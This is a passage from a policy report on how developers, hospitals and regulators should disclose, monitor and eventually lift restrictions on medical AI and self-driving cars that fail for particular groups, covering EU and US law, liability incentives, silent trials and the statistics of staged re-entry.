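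Lee and colleagues argue that a hospital should link every disclosed limitation to a named reviewer, a decision, and a plan for monitoring or correction. They warn that documentation can become mere paperwork if nobody has the authority to act on it. For group B, the hospital's AI committee would decide that clinicians must read those tests, and a committee member would check that they do.

### Who needs to know

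The same failure calls for different information depending on who receives it.

| Audience | What they can do | What they need besides the basic disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Users, such as doctors | Disregard or double-check a result | A reminder when they open an affected patient's case |
| Buyers, such as hospitals | Refuse the system, restrict it or provide extra staff | Full results by group, and a contract that requires updates |
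| Regulators | Order a restriction, a correction or more testing | The underlying data, soon after the developer has it |
| The public | Avoid the system, complain or press for limits | A plain statement of who is at risk and where |

Lee and colleagues want sellers to give hospitals a file that describes the patients the model was tested on, its results for subgroups and the known ways it fails. They also want the contract to give the hospital access to the data it needs for its own checks, and to require the seller to monitor the model and respond to incidents.

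A warning can protect people only if they receive it in time and can avoid the danger. A wheelchair user at a crossing has probably not read the car company's website and can't tell which software an approaching car is running. Even with a perfect warning, the wheelchair user could avoid the risk only by staying off the road, and would then bear the burden of a product that somebody else chose to use.

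Disclosure can still help bystanders indirectly, by informing somebody who can press for limits on the cars, as Austin's school district did with Waymo.

Regulators don't always find out either. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias in the police's face recognition algorithm about 14 months after police chiefs did, although it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies throughout. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told". The ICO asked the Home Office for urgent clarity before deciding what to do.

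British law requires organisations to report serious personal data breaches to the ICO within 72 hours, but a biased algorithm is not in itself such a breach. A duty to report bias found in testing would have given the regulator a chance to question the police's decision to return to the lower threshold.

A regulator may also keep what it learns to itself. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the agency sent compliance demands to four of its six AI suppliers in the first three months, over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. The public found out only because a campaign group sued for the records.

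A company sometimes has good reason to tell regulators and buyers more than it tells the public. If a chatbot company published a list of the languages in which its safeguards fail, it would help attackers. It could give the list to a regulator and publish a less specific statement until it had fixed the problem. This reason for withholding details does not apply to a medical model's miss rate in group B.

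### Whether people read and act on disclosures

Since January 2025, federally certified medical-record software in America has had to supply 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, such as an alert for sepsis. These include the tool's intended patients, known limits and performance. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification scheme, is abolishing the requirement. According to Nonalgorithmic, one reason is that clinicians rarely opened the "model cards" containing these facts while treating patients.

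That is believable, but it doesn't show that clinicians found the cards useless, because some of those who never opened a card may not have been able to. A leaflet from the same office, ASTP/ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), explains that each customer decides who can see the information, and urges clinicians to make sure their organisation gives them access.

Most people who commented on the repeal opposed it. Some argued that the real readers of the cards were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. A purchasing committee that reads a card once can protect thousands of patients, even if no doctor looks at it.

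Many hospitals do little checking, though. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of the American hospitals they studied used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. The data are from 2023, before the model-card requirement, so they don't show how many hospitals used the cards.

Research on drugs suggests that warnings to doctors have uneven effects. Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues (2012) reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings about drug risks. Some warnings changed behaviour quickly, but many had a delayed effect or none. People also stop paying attention to on-screen reminders. In a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

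A developer should therefore show a warning only when it applies. In the two-group example, an alert shown only for group B would interrupt clinicians for one patient in ten. If the model shouldn't be used for group B at all, the software could withhold results for that group.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. "When appropriate", they must also report performance for the specific people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used.

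This provision comes closer than most laws to requiring the disclosure described above, but it has gaps. Providers and regulators may disagree about when reporting by group is appropriate. It doesn't require a comparison with the baseline. It covers people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, which doesn't clearly include bystanders. The instructions go to the deployer, who may not pass them on to patients.

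The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 13 is in the second section. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

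The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, put most medical AI in the group whose duties start later and left road vehicles mainly to separate safety laws. European medical device law already requires instructions to state the intended patients, contraindications and remaining risks, but it doesn't specifically require error rates by ethnicity or skin tone.

### American rules on medical AI

American law treats a device as misbranded if its labelling is misleading, including by omitting important facts. A manufacturer that knows its model fails for a group and doesn't disclose it therefore takes a legal risk. The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also recommends that labelling describe performance in important subgroups and any known limitations. For pulse oximeters, a January 2025 draft proposed testing on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, up from ten people in the previous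 guidance, and made recommendations for labelling. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, but following it is usually the easiest way to get a device authorised.

Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. A model that meets its specification on average but misses more cases in one group may not count as malfunctioning, so a subgroup failure that the company knows about could go unreported.

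Model cards were especially important for the many predictive tools in medical records that fall outside FDA device review. The office originally proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removes only 14, but it still drops the model cards and a requirement for developers to manage the tools' risks. From 28 December 2026, when the repeal takes effect, a hospital that wants the information will have to demand it in the contract. A large hospital group can probably do that, but a small rural hospital may not have enough bargaining power.

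ONC argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal rules against discrimination. Those rules implement Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which covers health programmes that receive federal money. AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* forbids providers to use decision tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find.

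The duty to search clearly covers a kidney test that adjusts for race, but it arguably doesn't cover an X-ray model that receives only an image, even if that model misses far more disease in Black patients. The general ban on discrimination still applies to both.

"Reasonable efforts" can include asking the developer for information, reading medical journals and analysing complaints, according to the National Law Review. The health department didn't prescribe particular safeguards. In a 2024 leaflet, the office promoted the model cards as a way to help comply with this rule, so the repeal removes one of the easiest ways for hospitals to meet a duty they still have.

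The Section 1557 rule on decision tools remains in force. A federal court struck down other parts of the regulations in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the rest still applied.

A change to another civil rights law could weaken the rule in practice. In July 2026, HHS, the federal health department, ended liability for unintended racial disparities under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that an unintended racial gap in a model's errors no longer breaks either law.

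HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. A hospital that keeps using a model after learning about a racial gap could therefore be asked why. But in constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has long distinguished between knowing that a policy will hurt a group and intending that harm, so the hospital's knowledge alone may not be enough to show intentional discrimination.

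The July change also removed a provision that had let federally funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were serving poorly. Its removal makes a safeguard that applies only to one racial group harder to defend than one based on measured skin tone or image quality.

### Vehicle defects

An American vehicle manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety-related defect must tell NHTSA within five working days. It must also notify the owners and provide a free remedy. The law defines vehicle safety as protecting the public from unreasonable risk, so a defect that endangers only pedestrians counts.

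Notifying owners achieves little when the company that makes the driving system also runs the fleet, as Waymo does. The useful part of the recall duty is the report to NHTSA, which the agency publishes. A recall doesn't by itself take the cars off the road, and Waymo's school bus recall left its cars in service.

The law sets no threshold for how much worse a car must perform for one group before it counts as defective. Courts have looked for a significant number of failures, taking into account how dangerous each one is. A company whose cars fail to detect wheelchair users might see so few of them injured that it sincerely concludes it has nothing to report.

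Misleading the agency is riskier. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report about the crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

### Product liability

Someone hurt by a known failure may also sue the manufacturer. American product liability law varies by state, but courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and whether the warnings were adequate. The American Law Institute says in an influential summary that a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have used. If Cruise could easily have slowed its cars near schools, a warning that they had difficulty with children would have been a weak defence.

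California has let bystanders bring strict product liability claims since 1969. Its supreme court reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product. In medicine, a manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, so the patient's protection depends on the doctor reading the warning.

A new EU directive on product liability applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. Anyone who suffers injury or other covered damage from a defective product can claim, including a bystander such as a pedestrian, and claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the needs of the group of users it is meant for. According to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective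 product safe.

If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results by subgroup. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The claimant must still show that the defect caused the injury. This is difficult when a model misses 40% of cases in one group and 10% in another, because even a fair model would have missed some of the same patients.

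### How liability for clinicians affects developers

Hospitals and clinicians bear the duties under Section 1557, although developers decide how an AI tool works. *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study the consequences of this split. In the model, a firm first chooses how accurate to make an AI tool for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, knowing that accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. A doctor then decides whether to use the tool for each patient. The firm earns a fee for each use, and the doctor may also be paid.

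If the tool is less accurate for the disadvantaged group and the doctor follows a wrong recommendation for one of its members, the doctor bears a liability cost. If the tool is equally accurate for both groups, there is no such cost. For a doctor who cares equally about the patient's outcome and their own finances, the rule for using the tool on a disadvantaged patient is

(*ρ* − *α*) × *b* > *c* − *r* + (1 − *ρ*) × *ℓ*

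Here *ρ* is the tool's accuracy for that group, and *α* is how sure the doctor already is that the more likely of two treatments is right. The right treatment is worth *b*, using the tool costs the patient *c* and earns the doctor *r*, and *ℓ* is the liability. The last term is zero for advantaged patients, and for everyone if the tool is equally accurate for both groups. More liability therefore always leads the doctor to use an existing tool for fewer disadvantaged patients.

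The firm may respond by redesigning the tool. In the paper's numerical example, *b* is 2, *c* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.5. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas at different levels of liability.

| Liability | Accuracy, advantaged | Accuracy, disadvantaged | Doctor uses tool, advantaged | Doctor uses tool, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2% | 73.9% | 82.3% | 37.9% |
| 0.089 | 96.2% | 75.0% | 82.3% | 37.8% |
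| Just below 0.375 | 96.2% | 78.4% | 82.3% | 38.7% |
| 0.375 or more | 83.5% | 83.5% | 57.1% | 57.1% |

Luan and colleagues emphasise that a little liability makes doctors use the tool less for disadvantaged patients, but that more liability reverses this by giving the firm a reason to improve the tool. In this example, the initial drop is only a tenth of a percentage point. If the firm can't or won't change the tool, use for disadvantaged patients would fall much further, from 37.9% to about 28% as liability rose to 0.375.

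At 0.375, the firm switches to a tool that is equally accurate for both groups. It does this mostly by reducing accuracy for the advantaged group, which falls by 13 points, while accuracy for the disadvantaged group rises by 5. Doctors then use the tool on many more disadvantaged patients. Because doctors are paid for each use, they use it even when it is too unlikely to change the treatment to justify its cost to the patient. By the paper's formulas, both groups are worse off after the switch in this example, and both would be better off if doctors never used the tool.

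The last result depends heavily on the numbers used. A cost to the patient equal to 30% of the value of the right treatment seems high for software that reads an existing X-ray. Luan and colleagues also find cases in which requiring equal accuracy helps disadvantaged patients, and they don't argue against regulating disparities.

The model's liability rule is also simpler than the real one. Section 1557 requires reasonable efforts, but it doesn't make a doctor pay for every wrong recommendation from a tool that is less accurate for some groups. It also doesn't exempt a tool that is equally accurate for all groups from the general ban on discrimination. In the model, the doctor knows the tool's accuracy for each group, which real doctors often can't find out.

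Still, the concern about existing tools is reasonable. The AHA, which represents American hospitals, raised a similar concern about the proposed rule, warning that it could deter useful algorithms. Regulators could reduce the problem by penalising clinicians for ignoring a disclosed limit, but not for using a model that does better than the group's baseline. In the two-group example, a doctor could then use the version that finds 75% of cases in B without penalty, despite the gap between B and A.

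### Whether liability discourages testing

A developer that tests its model on a small group may create evidence against itself, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to run the test. In a case over the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision, the evidence included Ford's own crash tests. In 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

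A duty to disclose can add to the temptation not to test. Suppose a test on group B costs a company $200,000 and has a 30% chance of finding a failure. Announcing a good result would bring in $400,000, and announcing a failure would cost $1 million in lost sales. If the company can keep quiet about a failure, the test has an expected gain of $80,000 ($280,000 − $200,000). If it must publish whatever it finds, the test has an expected loss of $220,000 ($280,000 − $300,000 − $200,000), so the duty would lead the company not to test.

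In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found that compulsory disclosure gives consumers more of the information that firms have, but can lead firms to gather less of it. That problem remains when firms are liable only for negligence. It disappears under strict liability, because a firm then pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it knew of the risk.

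The law already removes some of the advantage of not knowing about a defect. Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer can escape liability for an undiscovered defect only if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may modify this defence. The defence would not cover a defect that an ordinary subgroup test would have revealed. NHTSA says a carmaker can't postpone its duty to report a defect by putting off the decision that one exists.

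British public bodies also have a duty to investigate. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken equality law by not doing enough to find out whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex, and the ruling did not require proof that it was.

There is little direct evidence on how often fear of liability stops AI developers from testing. But the incentive not to test is strong enough that regulators shouldn't rely on disclosure duties alone. They should also require companies to test a product before selling it, so that companies can't avoid a bad result by not looking for one. The FDA does this when it makes manufacturers of skin cancer devices test them across skin types.

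Privacy law can also hinder testing for bias by ethnicity, which usually requires processing sensitive data. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's July amendments extended the legal basis for processing data to detect bias, so European developers can start testing well before the duty to report performance by group takes effect.

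## Monitoring a restriction and deciding when to lift it

A test before launch covers one version of a system on one set of cases. After launch, the software changes, and so do the patients or roads it is used on. A developer that has restricted a system therefore needs to watch for new failures and decide when the restriction can end. It will probably decide more honestly if it writes the rules for lifting the restriction before it has sales to protect.

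### A plan written before release

Lee and colleagues want each review of a medical AI system to end in one of four actions. The table gives a sample trigger for each action, using the hospital from the two-group example. The hospital uses the first model on group A, leaves group B to clinicians, and is testing a new version for group B.

| Action | Example trigger |
|---|---|
| Proceed | The new version finds more of B's cases than clinicians do, by a margin that chance can't explain, with no more false alarms |
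| Enrich the data or validate further | The result for B comes from fewer than 150 cases |
| Restrict use or add safeguards | Among patients over 80 in group A, the model misses more cases than clinicians would |
| Pause or retire | A patient in B is seriously harmed because staff used the model despite the restriction (pause), or the same failure returns after a fix (retire) |

The plan should also list what staff will count for each group. Five missed cases are hard to interpret unless the hospital knows how many people in the group had the disease. Lee and colleagues would also track delays, complaints and how often staff override the model. A hospital that restricts the model should count how often someone breaks the restriction.

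Lee and colleagues want a formal review after the severe incidents and clusters of complaints described earlier, and also whenever a system breaches a performance limit that the hospital set for a group in advance. In a small group, chance alone will cause some breaches. Suppose the hospital starts using a version that finds 75% of cases in B, which has about eight cases a month, and reviews the model whenever it misses at least half of a month's cases. The chance of a needless review is 11% each month, and the chance of at least one in a year is 77%. If the model got worse and began missing 40% of cases, this rule would take about two and a half months on average to trigger a review. These false alarms and this delay are reasonable if a breach only starts a review, but not if it switches the model off.

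Lee and colleagues want every hospital to name the person or committee that can restrict, pause or retire a model, because developers, hospitals and regulators share responsibility, which can leave nobody in charge. It makes sense to let one senior clinician pause a model immediately but require a committee to restart it. A needless pause means a few days of care without the model, while a delay in stopping a dangerous model could do lasting harm.

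*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes numerical triggers for a model that predicts sepsis. The software rejects any new version that finds fewer than 65% of cases. It sends a version to clinicians for review if that version finds fewer than 66%, or falls more than 1.5 percentage points below the original model's 72.3%. One new version found 70.2% and went to review, although it was well above the minimum. A separate alarm covers the version already in use, because that version may be unsafe even when an update is rejected.

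The paper describes these thresholds as illustrative. The share of cases found differed by up to 12 percentage points between age groups or sexes without breaching any of the paper's fairness limits, so a hospital that adopted the design would need to set its own limits for each group.

### How many cases without a failure

Suppose a car company wants to show that its cars fail to yield to fewer than 1 in 1,000 wheelchair users. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

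(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The company therefore needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If its test cars yield to 2,000 pedestrians a day and 1% of those pedestrians use wheelchairs, it gets 20 such encounters a day and needs 150 days. If many of the encounters are with the same few people, it needs longer.

Even a good system can easily fail this test. A car that fails once in 3,000 encounters is three times better than the standard, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a failure. The company can improve its chances of passing by using a test that covers more encounters and allows a failure or two.

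| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Days at 20 a day | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 150 | 37% |
| 1 | 4,700 | About 240 | 53% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 315 | 65% |

The company has to choose a row before it starts, because moving down a row each time a car fails gives a bad system several chances to pass.

A new software version can restart the count, because earlier encounters are evidence only about the old version. Waymo's school bus problem began with a routine release in August 2025, so a perfect record in July would not have shown how the cars would behave in September. A company that updates its cars every six weeks would collect only 840 encounters per version, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 280.

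Replaying recorded encounters through the new software can save much of this time. Replay works well for a model that reads X-rays, because the image is the same whichever version reads it. For a car, replay can show whether the new version detects a wheelchair user, but not how that person would have reacted if the car had braked earlier. The test also becomes easier each time developers adjust the software to pass on the same recordings.

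In group B, a new version of the diagnostic model only has to beat clinicians, who find 70% of cases. It doesn't have to miss as few as 1 in 1,000, which few diagnostic models achieve. If the new version's true rate is 80%, the hospital needs about 150 cases for an 80% chance of showing that it is better, treating the clinicians' rate as known. Collecting that many takes 18 months at 100 cases a year.

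### The trap in excluding a group

All these calculations assume that new cases keep arriving, but an excluded group produces no data from use. If a model is never used on children, it will cause no incidents involving them, so the absence of incidents is not a reason to lift the restriction. Meanwhile, the model may improve for adults as their cases accumulate, so the performance gap between children and adults can grow while the restriction is in place.

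Restricting a system can cut off the data needed to decide when to lift the restriction, and this problem is worse for self-driving cars than for hospitals. A hospital that doesn't use a model on children still X-rays them and can use the images later, but a company that keeps its cars away from schools collects no data there unless it sends test cars.

### Running the system silently

A hospital can collect data on an excluded group without putting those patients at risk by running the model silently, with its predictions hidden from staff. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, published in 2026, describes a trial of a model that predicts length of stay at Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital. The hospital ran the model on 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024 and compared its predictions with how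 long patients actually stayed.

Silent running also gives a cleaner measurement than live use. In live use, if a nurse acts on a correct warning and the patient recovers, the warning can look like a false alarm in the records. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends using the silent period to check performance by subgroup and estimate how many alerts staff would get. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* also proposes counting how often the model is run on patients it isn't designed for, so that a hospital would know how many people a restriction affects.

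The hospital still needs to find out which patients were ill. Checking a predicted length of stay is easy, because every patient eventually leaves, but checking for missed disease is much harder. Suppose group B has 100 cases, of which the new version finds 75 and clinicians find 70, with 60 found by both. If the hospital knows only about the cases its clinicians found, it will conclude that they found all 70 and the model only 60, so the model will look worse even though it found more. To avoid this, someone has to investigate the patients whom only the model flagged, soon enough to treat them.

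In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, NHS researchers prepared software for live use with a silent trial, in which they hid its results from radiologists and reviewed them afterwards. They used the findings to choose the software's settings and write its safety case. But a silent trial can't show whether radiologists would trust the software too much. According to the 2026 review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is no formal guidance on how to run silent trials, and researchers report them in very different ways.

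### Recruiting the missing group

When ordinary use would supply cases too slowly, researchers can recruit the people they need for a study. A skin clinic that sees one melanoma on dark skin a year could wait decades for a useful sample, but a study at 50 such clinics could collect 50 cases in a year. The post-market study of DermaSensor is a current example.

A car company can run tests on a closed track with hired wheelchair users or dummies. These tests are better for finding a failure than for proving that it is gone. At 60 runs a day, the company would complete 3,000 runs in 50 days, but 3,000 runs with ten people are much weaker evidence than encounters with 3,000 strangers. People on a test track also know that a car is coming.

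### Returning in stages

In a staged re-entry, the developer lifts the restriction for a few places or people first and continues only if the results are good. California has a similar requirement for new vehicles, which manufacturers must test with a safety driver before they test without one (Insurance Journal). Of the three methods, only staged re-entry tests the whole system in ordinary use, but it also exposes people to the remaining risk.

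Waymo's return to freeways in 2026 shows how the stages of lifting a restriction can be too short. Waymo stopped freeway driving in May over the construction zone failures and didn't say when it expected to resume (Curry, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It restarted in Phoenix in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). San Francisco and Los Angeles were to follow within days, according to Gizmodo. Waymo said it had installed software "designed to improve performance around freeway construction zones", but that statement doesn't describe how well the software worked.

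The cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, and California then banned them from its freeways. A few days in one city would probably not have revealed the problem. Suppose Waymo's cars met 500 freeway closures a day across the country that autumn. Eleven incidents in 40 days would then be about one per 1,800 closures. If the Phoenix stage had included 100 closures, there would have been a 95% chance of no incidents. A company should therefore end each stage after a set number of relevant cases rather than a set number of days.

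### Update plans that regulators approve in advance

A medical device company that fixes a failure may need the regulator's permission to release the new version. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a company can get that permission in advance. With its original application, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

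Such a plan can cover retraining a model for a group that lacked data at launch. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company improves ventilator software for patients with a particular condition once it has collected enough data on them. The company can release the update if it follows the agreed protocol, but it needs a new application if it has to use a reference standard other than the one in the plan.

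The group generally has to be within the device's original indications, because the FDA thinks most changes to the indications are hard to judge ahead of time. The wording of a restriction therefore affects how easily a company can lift it. DermaSensor's label includes people with darker skin but advises caution, so a plan could in principle cover the evidence needed to remove that advice. The label excludes people under 40, so adding them would probably require a new application.

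The FDA wants companies to compare each update with both the previous version and the original. Otherwise, five updates that each lost 2 percentage points could together lose 10 without any single loss looking serious. The FDA also asks how companies will detect changes in subgroups and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under such a plan. Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Version 2 also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 when that information is missing. Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 found 44.6% of cases, compared with 41.0%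 for version 1. The plan allowed the share of cases found to fall by up to 10 percentage points, and the confidence interval ruled out a fall of more than about 1.2.

The result is much weaker evidence about particular groups. The plan called for a check that no subgroup did worse, but the paper describes its subgroup results as exploratory. About 43 of the patients were not white, and only about 12 of them would have had the disease if it was as common among them as among the others. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases in patients whose lung capacity was still good, so the update did not reduce that failure. Three of the paper's five authors work for the manufacturer.

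### How monitoring fails

Monitoring by group is impossible if nobody records the group. A hospital that records skin type for 40% of its patients needs two and a half times as long to collect the same number of cases as one that records it for all of them, and the patients whose skin type it records may not be typical. A report of "no incidents on dark skin" might mean only that the incident forms had no field for skin type.

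Unreported incidents weaken the 3/*n* calculation in a similar way. If staff report only one failure in ten, 3,000 cases without a reported failure count as only about 300, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Afdideh and colleagues cite a study of the FDA's adverse event database, which found that the database can't capture a gradual decline in a model's accuracy because a decline isn't a reportable event. A company or hospital therefore has to look for failures itself, for example through the random specialist checks described earlier.

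Drift, a change in the patients or in how their data relate to their illness, is especially hard to detect in small groups. Afdideh and colleagues tested whether their software could detect when patients' data came from a different hospital. It did so reliably with batches of 500 patients and raised no false alarms, but it missed some changes in smaller batches. A group with 200 patients a year would take two and a half years to fill a batch of 500. The software also detects only changes in the model's input data, so it would miss a change in which illness the same symptoms indicate.

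Temporary limits can become permanent because nobody has to reconsider them. The company has already sold its product to the majority, and the excluded group is expensive to study. Regulation can add to the cost. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that an update in Europe may require a new assessment, so manufacturers often leave their models unchanged. The proposed reform would allow update plans like the FDA's.

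An expiry date doesn't help if the restriction then lapses or renews automatically. Lapsing exposes the excluded group to a system that nobody has shown to be safe for them, and automatic renewal lets the company ignore the date. A regulator could instead let the company keep selling to the majority only if it collects an agreed number of cases from the excluded group. NICE's three-year limit on DERM is a step towards this, but NICE hasn't said how many cancers on black or brown skin would be enough.
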